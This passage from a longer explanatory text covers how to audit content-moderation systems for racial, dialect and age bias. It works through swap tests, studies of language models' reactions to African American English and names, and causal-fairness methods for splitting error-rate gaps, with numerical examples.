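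These figures concern attacks on young or old people, not errors in moderating their own posts. Teenagers' slang changes quickly, and adults who label it may miss its insults or take offence at its jokes. To find out whether a system removes too many of teenagers' posts, an auditor would need a recent sample of them, labelled by people of about the same age, and a comparable sample from older users. A platform could assemble samples by age more easily than by race, because most users have given it a date of birth. However, children who lied about their age to open an account would be in the wrong group.

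## Changing only the apparent speaker

If error rates differ between two groups, the cause could be who wrote the posts, or it could be differences in topic, tone or vocabulary. A swap test rules out those other explanations by changing only the apparent identity or dialect in a post and recording whether the decision changes.

### Running a swap test

The auditor first has to know what information the moderation system receives. If it receives the author's profile, the auditor can vary the name, the photo or a stated identity. If it receives only text, changing the account name cannot affect the decision, so the auditor has to vary the dialect or a phrase such as "as a Black woman".

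The next step is to collect messages that deserve the same treatment whoever wrote them, and to make a version of each message for each group. Using many names or photos keeps one unusual name from determining the result. A model can judge every version, in separate requests and in random order. A human moderator who saw two versions of the same message would guess the purpose of the test, so each moderator should see only one, chosen at random.

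Suppose an auditor of the platform in the numerical example submits 1,000 harmless posts twice, once under a name typical of each group. The system removes 15 posts under both names, 25 only under the group B name and 5 only under the group A name. The removal rates are 4% and 2%, so the estimated effect of the name is (25 − 5) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If *b* decisions out of *n* change in one direction and *c* in the other, the standard error of the effect is

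√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

The standard error of the difference here is 0.54 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points. Two separate samples of 1,000 posts each, with the same two removal rates, would give a wider interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points because the posts themselves would differ.

An average effect can hide changes that cancel out. If 15 posts had changed in each direction, the effect would be zero, even though 3% of the decisions would have changed with the name. Some of those changes might have nothing to do with names, since a language model does not always give the same answer to the same post. The auditor can estimate how often this happens by submitting some posts twice, unchanged.

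A matched-guise test is a swap test that changes only the way of speaking. It comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' intelligence, trustworthiness or other traits. A conjoint experiment instead sets several features of a post at random, each independently of the others. Because the other features balance out, the effect of an author's apparent race is the difference in the average decision between posts whose authors appear to be of one race and posts whose authors appear to be of another. The design can also show whether one feature's effect depends on another, for example whether a model treats a slur differently when the author appears to be Black.

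### Dialect and names

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied the matched-guise test to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE and translated each into standard American English. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They found similar results with unrelated tweets in each dialect, which they also tested because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

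The 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English (AAE) with worse traits than Americans attributed to African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, which began in 1933. When asked about African Americans by name, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive traits. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the pattern. These models are obsolete, and the experiments did not test content moderation.

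*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on names and dialect. In the first experiment, models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about short self-introductions that differed only in the first name. In the second, they judged 15 introductions and 20 confrontational or frustrated messages, each written in standard English and in AAE. The table gives the average percentage-point change in "yes" answers.

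| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |
| Toxic | not asked | +9.1 |

The last row matters most for moderation. Eighteen of the 19 models called the messages toxic more often when they were in AAE. The closest question in the names experiment was whether the person was aggressive. Black names raised the rate of "yes" answers by 1.2 points on average. The rate rose in 18 of the 19 models, but the increase was statistically significant in only one.

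Agreement among 18 models is weaker evidence than it sounds because they all judged the same texts, so any oddity in those texts would skew all the results in the same direction. The toxicity result is based on only 20 messages. In the dialect experiment, each request contained ten texts, usually a mixture of both dialects, and the contrast may have widened the gap.

Törnberg suggests that names have less effect than dialect because developers have corrected the most noticeable bias. The hiring results fit this explanation, since Black names slightly helped applicants while AAE hurt them badly. Hofmann and colleagues also found a contrast between models' answers about African Americans and their responses to AAE. But dialect may also have more effect because rewriting a whole message is a much bigger change than swapping a name, and because informal grammar is directly relevant to a question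 about professional tone. Whatever the reason, an auditor who swapped only names could miss a system's bias against AAE.

### Names, faces and slurs together

Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave models a hate speech policy and simulated social media posts to judge. The models were multimodal, meaning that they could process images as well as text. A companion paper, Davidson's *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (2025), describes the design. Each post was an image resembling a screenshot from X, with these features set at random:

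- no slur, a generic insult, or one of five slurs (sexist, homophobic, racist, anti-white or reclaimed)
- swearing or none
- one of 50 messages
- one of 50 author profiles, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women, white men and anonymous accounts
- no reply, a reply that agrees or a reply that disagrees
- many likes or few

Multiplying the options gives 7 × 2 × 50 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 210,000 posts. For comparison, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 random pairs and judged which post in each pair was more likely to break the policy.

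Davidson found that larger, more advanced models used context much as the participants did. Biases related to demographics and particular words persisted, especially in smaller models. Some models reacted strongly to the faces. Prompting could make models more sensitive to context but could not eliminate that sensitivity, so a platform cannot rely on instructing a model to ignore the author.

This need not contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found more dialect prejudice in larger models. Davidson varied names and faces but did not translate the messages between dialects, so the conjoint experiment could not have detected that prejudice. A model can handle visible identities well and still react badly to AAE. The conjoint experiment also gave models a policy to apply, while the dialect experiments had them judge a text or its author without one. Testing models on the same messages in different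 dialects, under a real platform policy, would be closer to actual moderation than either kind of experiment.

The participants may have shared some of the models' prejudices, so the human benchmark has limits too. People and models had to pick one post from each pair, even when both were harmless, so their choices can't be converted into removal rates.

Borderline posts are worth including in a swap test. When both posts in a pair contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer to choose, and three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, wrote much more. In some of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited secondary details such as the author's identity in its written reasoning. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but if identity does matter in close cases, a test made up only of obvious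 abuse and obvious small talk could miss its effect.

Kamruzzaman and Kim's *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* compared racial cues in text with racial cues in images. The study gave four small open models 1,500 texts for each of two tasks, rating politeness and offensiveness. The cue was either a phrase such as "a Black woman" or one of 300 photographs. Gaps between races were generally larger with the phrases than with the photographs, and the phrase "Black" made several models much more likely to answer "very offensive".

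Part of the difference could arise because the models did not always recognise race from faces. In a separate check, Llama 3.2 identified the race of only 76% of the Black people pictured, which would weaken any effect. But Gemma 3 identified 99% and also showed a smaller gap with faces, so recognition cannot fully explain the difference.

This study is weak evidence about bias against speakers, however, because the prompts asked how a reader of a given race and gender would rate the text, rather than varying the speaker. If a model predicts that Black women will find a certain insult more offensive than white men do, the prediction may be right or may reflect a stereotype, but it doesn't penalise Black women for what they write. Adding the reader's race and gender rarely brought the models' ratings closer to those of real readers, which suggests that these predictions were mostly poor.

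### Changing the group a post mentions

Other swap tests change an identity term in the message itself, and so test how a system treats the people a post is about. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a toxicity classifier that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. For a comment *x*, they defined the gap as

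gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all swapped versions *x′*

where *f* is the classifier's score. On short harmless comments the average gap was 0.140.

The researchers' attempts to close the gap show two ways a classifier can pass a swap test without being fair. One version replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. Its gap was zero, but it scored both example sentences at 0.61, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed both. The researchers trained another version to score swapped comments alike. Its gap fell to 0.002 for terms used in training, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for terms not used in training. Auditors should therefore check accuracy as well as consistency, and test with terms the developer did not use in training.

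Some current models still fail such tests. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song ran four recent language models on 421 HateCheck sentence templates, filling each with the names of seven groups. Every model had a balanced accuracy above 95% on the full test suite, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points.

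The models' stated reasons also differed. Hy4 often called a hostile sentence about "women like you" a personal dislike, but treated the same wording about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the difference.

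On the full test suite, the models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more than others. Most of that difference disappeared when Wang and Song used the swaps to compare identical sentences, because the suite contains reclaimed slurs for only some of the groups. The evidence on harmless sentences is more limited, with 96 templates compared with 325 hateful ones.

### What else changes with the speaker

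A name can signal class and age as well as race. Törnberg chose names that a language model strongly associated with one group. The list of Black women's names includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, while the white women's list includes Madison. A model that reacts differently to Bessie and Madison may be responding to their apparent generation. Some names common among Black Americans may also suggest a poorer family. An auditor can match names by birth decade and parents' education, and check whether decisions vary as much within racial groups as between them.

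If a system removes more posts from people with typically Black names because it associates those names with poverty, those people still lose their posts. But the auditor would need to know the reason to correct the system, and would be wrong to report the whole effect as a response to race.

Some social scientists make the more basic objection that race is a social category tied to history and circumstances, so it may make no sense to imagine changing a person's race and nothing else. Garg and colleagues reply that they alter only words in a text. That answer works for swap tests in general, but it means the tests measure only the effect of a signal of group membership, not what would have happened to the same person in another group.

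Swapping dialects can also alter the message. In AAE, "he be working" means he usually works, while "he is working" in standard English can mean he is working at this moment. Changing a word in a joke or an insult may make it milder.

The direction of translation matters too. Hofmann and colleagues translated real AAE tweets into standard English, while Törnberg created AAE versions by adding features such as "ain't" and double negatives to standard English. If the created versions resemble the mock AAE that some people post online to ridicule Black speakers, a model may be reacting partly to apparent parody. Fluent speakers should therefore check each pair. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), three native AAE speakers independently validated 2,000 examples without seeing any model's output.

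### When the answer should change

Some messages mean different things depending on who writes them. If a system allows a Black author to use a reclaimed slur but removes the same words from a white author, an auditor who demands the same decision for every speaker would count that as bias. A similar problem arises when the auditor changes the group mentioned instead of the speaker. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. When they trained a classifier to ignore such changes, it missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. In 27 of these, the identity term itself contributed to the insult.

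Models can make some of these distinctions when they know the speaker. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, an earlier study of GPT-4o, found that the model's decisions reflected norms about who may use reclaimed slurs, and that it made finer distinctions when given both a name and a face than when given only one. Chance and Chang found that models did poorly on reclaimed slurs, but some of the disagreement between the models and the annotators may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. The annotators labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt contained only a definition of the task. Supplying information about the author's group also lets a system discriminate directly.

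Mixing the two kinds of post can reverse the result of a swap test. Suppose 80% of an auditor's test posts are harmless whoever writes them, and 20% contain a slur that members of group B have reclaimed. The system's removal rates are as follows:

| Test posts | Apparent author from A | Apparent author from B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless from anyone (80%) | 2% | 4% |
| Slur reclaimed by B (20%) | 80% | 30% |
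| All | 17.6% | 9.2% |

The system removes group B's ordinary posts twice as often as group A's, and also removes 30% of the reclaimed uses of slurs, even though it appears to favour B in the overall figures. The auditor has to sort the posts before running the test, with help from members of the communities concerned, and analyse each kind separately. When only the apparent speaker changes, the decision should stay the same for ordinary posts but change for reclaimed slurs, and the auditor needs to measure how often it changes correctly.

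Even a well-designed swap test measures only the effect of one signal on the posts in the test. The signal's contribution to a gap on the platform also depends on how often each group uses it. Suppose adding the dialect marker from the earlier example raises the false positive rate by 2 percentage points. If the marker appears in 60% of group B's harmless posts and 5% of group A's, it accounts for (0.60 − 0.05) × 2, or 1.1 points of the 2-point gap. The other 0.9 points must come from other differences between the groups' posts or profiles.

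## Tracing the causal path from attribute to decision

A swap test measures how a system reacts to one signal. To explain the whole gap between groups A and B, an investigator also has to work out how group membership, the content of posts and the system's decisions are connected. The investigator can draw these connections as a causal graph and use it to calculate how much of the gap each one accounts for.

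Researchers developed these methods mainly for hiring, university admissions, lending and criminal justice, where the data are tables with columns such as age or prior offences. Moderation is harder to analyse because the main input is text, but it helps that a platform can rerun its own system.

### The moderation graph

A causal graph joins variables with arrows, and each arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. A simple graph for moderation has four variables: the author's group, whether a post contains dialect markers, its topic, and whether the platform removes it. The group can affect removal along three paths:

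- group → removal, for example when a reviewer reacts to a name or photo
- group → dialect → removal
- group → topic → removal

Dialect and topic are mediators, meaning variables that lie between the attribute and the decision.

The graph represents a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable. Each equation calculates its variable from those with arrows into it and from background factors that the graph leaves out, such as the author's mood. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that an arrow allows for a direct effect, which may be zero, while a missing arrow rules one out. Leaving an arrow out is therefore a stronger assumption than including it.

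The causal graph has to match the system. For a text-only classifier, it needs no direct arrow from group to removal, but it needs one if some decisions come from reviewers who can see the author's profile.

### Observing and intervening

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this deletes the arrows into that variable. P(removal | marker) is the share of posts with a dialect marker that the platform removes. P(removal | do(marker)) is the share it would remove if every post had one. The two differ when something else affects both dialect and removal.

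Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use an invented system that decides which teachers to fire to show how misleading the difference can be. The system fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with low marks and the same share of those whose classes started with high marks, so it appears to treat them equally. But a school's neighbourhood affects both the marks and the firing. In rich neighbourhoods the system fires 25% of teachers whose classes started with low marks, which is hard to see in the totals because few teachers there have such classes. The system would fire 13% of teachers if every class started with low marks and 4.4% if every class started with high marks.

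The calculation uses the adjustment formula

P(*y* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*y* | *a*, *c*) P(*c*)

where the sum runs over the values of the shared cause *c*, here the neighbourhood. The formula weights each neighbourhood by its share of all teachers, instead of its share of the teachers with that type of class. It gives the right answer only if *c* includes every cause that *a* and *y* share.

A swap test intervenes on the system's input, but nobody can intervene in the same way on the causal links from an author's group to dialect or topic.

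### Splitting the gap

Suppose the investigator looks for a set of dialect markers in the harmless posts of the numerical example and finds these rates:

| Harmless posts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share with markers | 10% | 60% |
| Removed, without markers | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Removed, with markers | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| Removed, overall | 2% | 4% |

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, start from the question an American court asked in employment cases, which was whether the employer would have acted the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else had been equal. They point out that this describes what statisticians call the natural direct effect. Let *R*(*g*, *D*(*h*)) be the removal decision if the system treated the author as a member of group *g*, while the author's dialect was what it would have been in group *h*. Then

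direct effect = E[*R*(B, *D*(A))] − E[*R*(A, *D*(A))]

indirect effect = E[*R*(B, *D*(B))] − E[*R*(B, *D*(A))]

where E means the average. The two effects add up to the total effect of the group.

Nobody can observe the middle case, in which the system treats authors as members of B but they write like members of A. If no unmeasured factor affects both group and removal, or both dialect and removal, the investigator can calculate the removal rate for this case by applying B's removal rates to A's mix of posts: 0.9 × 2.2% + 0.1 × 5.2% = 2.5%. Of the 2-point gap between the groups, 0.5 points (from 2% to 2.5%) are therefore a direct effect of group, and 1.5 points (from 2.5% to 4%) are an effect of group through dialect.

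The dialect part can also be calculated more simply. Dialect markers add 3 percentage points to the removal rate and are 50 percentage points more common in group B, so the dialect part is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. Group B loses 380 more harmless posts than it would at group A's rate, about 95 because of the direct effect and 285 because of dialect.

The split is this simple only because markers add 3 points to the removal rate in both groups. Suppose the platform instead removed 1% of B's harmless posts without markers and 6% of those with them, which still averages 4%. If B's members wrote like A's, the platform would remove 1.5% of their harmless posts, compared with 2% of A's, so the direct effect would be −0.5 points. But if A's members wrote like B's, the platform would remove 3.5% of their harmless posts, compared with 4% of B's, so the direct effect would be +0.5 points.

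Both calculations are correct. The platform favours members of B who write without markers and penalises those who write with them, so the sign of the average depends on how many of each are in the comparison. Reporting all four removal rates alongside the split avoids the problem.

Direct effects can cancel out completely in an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. With equal numbers of young and older applicants, the average direct effect of gender is zero, although gender affects every decision. They recommend measuring effects within narrower groups, such as each age band.

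### Other explanations for the same gap

An investigator cannot identify the cause of a gap between groups from the gap alone. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, largely because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two models of such a university, each with a gap of 14 percentage points. In one, gender affects admission only through the choice of department, while in the other the university favours men. An investigator could tell these models apart by comparing men's and women's admission rates within each department, but cannot make the equivalent check for a variable that nobody recorded.

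In the moderation example, the 0.5 "direct" points are the part of the gap that dialect does not explain. Suppose that 35% of B's harmless posts and 10% of A's are about policing, and that this topic adds 2 points to the removal rate regardless of group or dialect. Topic then accounts for (0.35 − 0.10) × 2 = 0.5 points, and no direct effect remains. If the classifier receives only text, the 0.5 points must come from features of the text other than dialect, such as topic.

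Age could explain the same 0.5 points. Suppose authors under 25 wrote 75% of B's harmless posts and 25% of A's, and the platform removes young authors' posts 1 point more often, whatever their group or dialect. Age would then account for (0.75 − 0.25) × 1 = 0.5 points. Race and age can be associated because of past migration or differences in birth rates, even though a person's race does not affect their age.

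| What the investigator has measured | Direct | Through dialect | Through topic | From age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Dialect and topic | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Dialect and age | 0 | 1.5 | – | 0.5 |

The part due to age is a spurious effect, because age is associated with race but not caused by it. It is spurious only with respect to race, so removing young people's harmless posts more often may still be age discrimination.

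Zhang and Bareinboim published formulas for all three effects in 2018, and Plečko and Bareinboim later built on them. Let *R*<sub>B</sub> be the decision if the author's group were B, and *R*<sub>B,W(A)</sub> the decision if the group were B but the mediators stayed as they would be in A. Then

direct effect = P(*R*<sub>B,W(A)</sub> | A) − P(*R*<sub>A</sub> | A)

indirect effect = P(*R*<sub>B,W(A)</sub> | A) − P(*R*<sub>B</sub> | A)

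spurious effect = P(*R*<sub>B</sub> | A) − P(*R*<sub>B</sub> | B)

observed gap = direct effect − indirect effect − spurious effect

The letter after each bar shows whose posts are averaged. The indirect and spurious effects are subtracted because they measure the change from B back to A. In the age version, the four probabilities are 2% for *R*<sub>A</sub> among A's authors, 2% for *R*<sub>B,W(A)</sub>, 3.5% for *R*<sub>B</sub> among A's authors and 4% for *R*<sub>B</sub> among B's. The effects are 0, −1.5 and −0.5 points, so the gap is 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 points.

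To use these formulas, the investigator sorts variables into the attribute, the outcome, mediators and shared causes. Plečko and Bareinboim call this template the Standard Fairness Model. The investigator doesn't have to specify the arrows within each category, such as whether topic affects dialect or the reverse, but must assume that no unmeasured causes link the categories.

That assumption is a weak point for text. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) shows that an unmeasured cause of both a mediator and the outcome can make an effect "non-identifiable", meaning that the data are compatible with more than one value. For example, people may use more dialect markers during heated arguments, and the system may remove more heated posts. If heat accounts for 1 of the 3 points that markers seem to add, and heated posts are equally common in both groups, dialect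 explains only 0.5 × 2 = 1 point of the gap, and the direct effect is 1 point instead of 0.5. Resubmitting the same posts with and without markers would show that markers add only 2 points.

### How a sample of harmless posts can mislead

False positive rates are calculated only from harmless posts, and this restriction can distort a causal analysis. Whether a post is harmless may depend on who wrote it or on how labellers react to its dialect. Selecting posts by a variable with several causes can make those causes look related when they are not, which is called collider bias.

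On a separate, hypothetical platform, 5% of each group's posts contain a slur that group B has reclaimed. The rules allow only group B to use it, and group A's posts containing it are the only violations. A text-only classifier removes 42% of posts with the slur and 2% of the rest, whoever wrote them, so it removes 4% of each group's posts overall. But its false positive rate is 2% for A and 4% for B, because removing a post with the slur is an error only when the author belongs to B.

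All the extra wrongful removals fall on group B, but changing an author's group would not change any decision. The classifier applies the same rule to both groups' words, and that rule affects the groups differently. An investigator who attributed the gap to prejudice against B's names or dialect would try to correct the wrong problem.

Biased labels can make a causal effect look too small, just as they can hide a gap in error rates. Suppose 20% of harmless posts are heated, whether or not they contain markers. Without markers, the platform removes 1% of the calm posts and 10% of the heated ones. Markers raise both rates by 3 percentage points, to 4% and 13%. If labellers mistake half of the heated posts with markers for abuse, those posts drop out of the "harmless" sample, and the measured removal rate for posts with markers falls from 5.8% to 5%. The rate for posts without markers is still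 2.8%, so markers appear to add only 2.2 points.

Analysing removals across all posts avoids this selection but mixes wrongful removals with justified ones. An investigator can run both analyses and look for the reason if the results differ. Separating out posts that contain reclaimed slurs would explain the first case, and having fluent speakers of the dialect relabel a sample would reveal the second.

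### Counterfactual fairness

Splitting a gap describes what a system does. Researchers have also used causal graphs to define what a fair system should do. The best-known definition is that of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For an author in group B whose post has features *x*, such as its dialect and topic, this means

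P(*R*<sub>B</sub> = 1 | *x*, B) = P(*R*<sub>A</sub> = 1 | *x*, B)

and the same must hold for every other post and group.

The investigator first estimates the background factors, such as mood, from the real post and the author's group. They then change the group in the model and recalculate everything that depends on it, including dialect and topic, while keeping the background factors fixed. In a swap test, by contrast, the tester changes only the signal they choose.

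The platform removes 5.2% of B's harmless posts that contain markers. Their authors might not have used markers if they had belonged to A. Markers appear in 10% of A's posts, but the data don't identify which of B's marker users would still have used them as members of A. If none would have, the removal rate for these posts would fall to 1.7%. If everyone who would use markers as a member of A would also use them as a member of B, then 10 in every 60 of B's marker users would have kept them, and the rate would be 2.2%.

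The answer therefore lies between 1.7% and 2.2%. Both bounds are far below 5.2%, so the platform fails the definition whatever the exact figure. *PC-Fairness* (2019) and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) use related methods for effects that data cannot determine exactly.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a prediction satisfies their definition of counterfactual fairness if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. This helps little in moderation, because a person's background can affect almost every word they write. A model can also use affected variables if the attribute's effects through them cancel out, but this requires a detailed causal model of how people write.

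"Counterfactual Fairness" uses car insurance to show why leaving out race is not enough. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more likely than others to drive aggressively or have accidents. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone would overcharge members of that race. In a linear model, adding race removes the overcharge. A swear word that is common both in everyday African American English and in everyone's hostile posts could have the same effect as the car's colour. This is the omitted-variable problem again, but here it can occur even when every label is accurate.

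Kusner and colleagues also warn against treating recorded outcomes as the truth. In another of their examples, police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol them more, not because more people there break the law. Past removals can have the same flaw if users report one group's posts more often than another's.

### Proxies and acceptable paths

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of a protected attribute on a decision. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes two definitions that require a judgement about which effects matter.

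Under their sceptical definition, a decision shows unresolved discrimination if any path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a "resolving variable", one whose influence people accept as non-discriminatory. If a platform accepts topic as a resolving variable but not dialect, then group → dialect → removal is unresolved discrimination.

Their benevolent definition accepts every path unless it passes through a variable that someone has identified as a proxy. A decision *R* shows no discrimination based on a proxy *P* if

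P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

for all values *p* and *p*′. With dialect as the proxy, the platform in the example fails. Group A wrote 80% of the harmless posts, so the platform would remove 4.8% of them if all had markers and 1.8% if none did. The two definitions differ most over variables that nobody has considered, such as the use of emojis. The sceptical definition counts any influence of the group through emojis as discrimination, while the benevolent one allows it.

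Deleting a proxy from the model's inputs does not necessarily satisfy the benevolent definition. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to a post's score for each word from a list of rude words, and posts contain an extra 0.5 such words on average when the author writes in the dialect. Dialect then raises the score by 0.05 even if the model has no separate dialect input. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the weight on the proxy has to cancel this influence:

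weight on proxy = −(weight on feature × proxy's effect on feature)

The model would have to detect the dialect and subtract 0.05.

Path-specific fairness allows each causal path from attribute to decision to be judged separately. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as the effect of an attribute along the unfair paths only. Chiappa and Gillam apply the idea to individuals, asking whether the decision would have been the same if the attribute had been different only along the unfair paths.

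An unfair path can run through several variables. Suppose dialect leads other users to report a post, and reports make removal more likely. If both this path and the direct one are unfair, a linear model gives

unfair effect = *a* + *b*(*c* + *d* × *e*)

where *a* is the direct effect, *b* is the difference in dialect between the groups, *c* is the classifier's reaction to dialect, *d* is the effect of dialect on reports and *e* is the effect of a report on removal. If the classifier adds 2 points for markers, markers make a report 10 percentage points more likely, and a report adds 10 points to the chance of removal, then the unfair effect is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2 + 0.1 × 10) = 2 points, the entire gap.

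Resubmitting these posts to the classifier alone would again show that markers add 2 points, not 3. The remaining point would come from users' reports rather than heated arguments. An investigator who tested only the classifier could not distinguish these explanations and would miss the discrimination that begins with other users.

### Whether race can be a cause

Swap tests face the objection that nobody can change a person's race and nothing else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, develop this objection for causal graphs, which treat sex or race as a trait that exists before the things it causes. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex or race, such as how others treat a person, are part of what defines the category.

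Kasirzadeh and Smart make a related criticism in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). Anyone applying counterfactual fairness must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. For example, a Black woman who writes in AAE might still write that way if she had been white and grown up on the same street, but probably not if she had been white and grown up in a typical white neighbourhood. The definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't determine which comparison is right.

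One reply is to change only what the decision-maker perceives, as swap tests do. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing the name on a job application, and Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies such as names. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that no one intends to change a person's race, but imagining the change still helps to separate the sources of a gap.

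Changing a name cannot show what would have happened to the same person in another group, but an investigator often doesn't need to know that. Dialect markers are 50 percentage points more common in group B's posts and add 3 percentage points to the chance of removal, so they account for 1.5 points of the gap whether or not race can be said to cause dialect. The objection is therefore a much bigger problem for counterfactual fairness than for the analysis of a particular system.

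### Graphs that data cannot confirm

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even with complete data and an agreed list of resolving variables, no criterion based only on those data can always determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two different causal graphs whose effects combine to produce identical data. Such a coincidence would be unusual in nature, but they argue that it arises easily when people design predictors.

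A mistaken graph can also make an unfair system look fair. Kilbertus (2021) warns in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that a classifier built to be fair under one set of causal assumptions will be unfair in use if those assumptions are wrong. Individual counterfactuals are especially fragile. As Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) note in *Capuchin*, statisticians know that data cannot reveal them, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

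Defenders of causal methods answer that every judgement about fairness depends on assumptions, and that a graph makes them visible. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) takes this position. The argument is partly persuasive, since an investigator who compares removal rates after adjusting for topic has also assumed something about topic. However, the assumptions shown in a graph can still be false.

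Some methods need fewer assumptions. Salimi and colleagues' method requires only a list of the variables through which the attribute can acceptably affect the outcome, not a complete causal model. Kilbertus developed tools that measure how unfair a classifier could become as unmeasured causes grow stronger.

A simple version of this sensitivity analysis can be done by hand. Suppose an unrecorded trait is 30 percentage points more common in B's posts than in A's. To explain the 0.5-point direct effect, the trait would have to raise the removal rate of posts that have it by about 1.7 points. To explain the whole 2-point gap, the increase would have to be about 6.7 points, more than twice the apparent effect of dialect markers. The investigator can then ask whether any plausible trait has an effect that large.

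In moderation, swap tests can settle part of the dispute because they check whether names, dialect and topic affect the classifier's decision. Causal links outside the system remain uncertain, including why groups differ in dialect and why users report certain posts.

### Who decides which paths are acceptable

Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of unfair paths a "domain specific issue" and give the example of a fitness test, which may be appropriate when hiring builders but not accountants. The path from gender through the test to the hiring decision is the same in both cases, so whether it is justified depends on the job.

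Dialect is one of the easier cases to judge. Rules against abuse do not forbid AAE, so a platform would struggle to defend an effect of the dialect itself on its decisions. Topic is less clear. A platform may have good reason to send posts about terrorism to reviewers, but that does not justify removing harmless ones more often. Swearing is harder still, because a platform may legitimately restrict it while knowing the restriction affects some groups more than others.

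Reclaimed slurs are again an exception. If the rules allow only group members to use them, blocking the direct path would force the system to treat members and outsiders alike.

Path-specific methods show how much the measured unfairness depends on which causal paths are judged acceptable. Suppose dialect accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and topic for 0.5. A platform that accepts the topic path will report an unfair effect of 1.5 points, while a critic who rejects it will report 2 points, even if they agree on the size of each effect. The danger is that the platform chooses both the system and the list of acceptable paths. Publishing the list and the size of each effect would let outsiders recalculate the total using their own judgements.

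### Rules that can leave everyone worse off

Nilforoshan and colleagues object to using causal definitions of fairness as rules for designing systems. They study a hypothetical college that can admit a limited number of applicants and wants more graduates and a diverse class. They prove that, for almost every statistical distribution of applicants, a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a broad set would prefer another available policy. These decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each racial group and differ only in how much they value diversity.

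In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, race affects educational opportunities, which in turn affect test scores. If race may not influence admission along this path, the college must ignore test scores and admit everyone with the same probability. This is because the definition requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been in the other group. If someone with any given score might have had any other score, the highest chance of admission must equal an average over everyone in the other group, which is possible only if all the chances are the same. When the model also includes age, which race does not affect, the college may admit people by age but still not by test score.

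The equivalent in moderation would be to remove posts at random, which would be absurd. The platform in the example removes 6,280 of its 100,000 posts. If it chose the same number at random, it would remove about 314 of the 5,000 abusive posts instead of 4,000, and about 5,966 harmless posts instead of 2,280. The false positive rate would be about 6.28% for both groups, but group B would lose about 1,193 harmless posts instead of 760.

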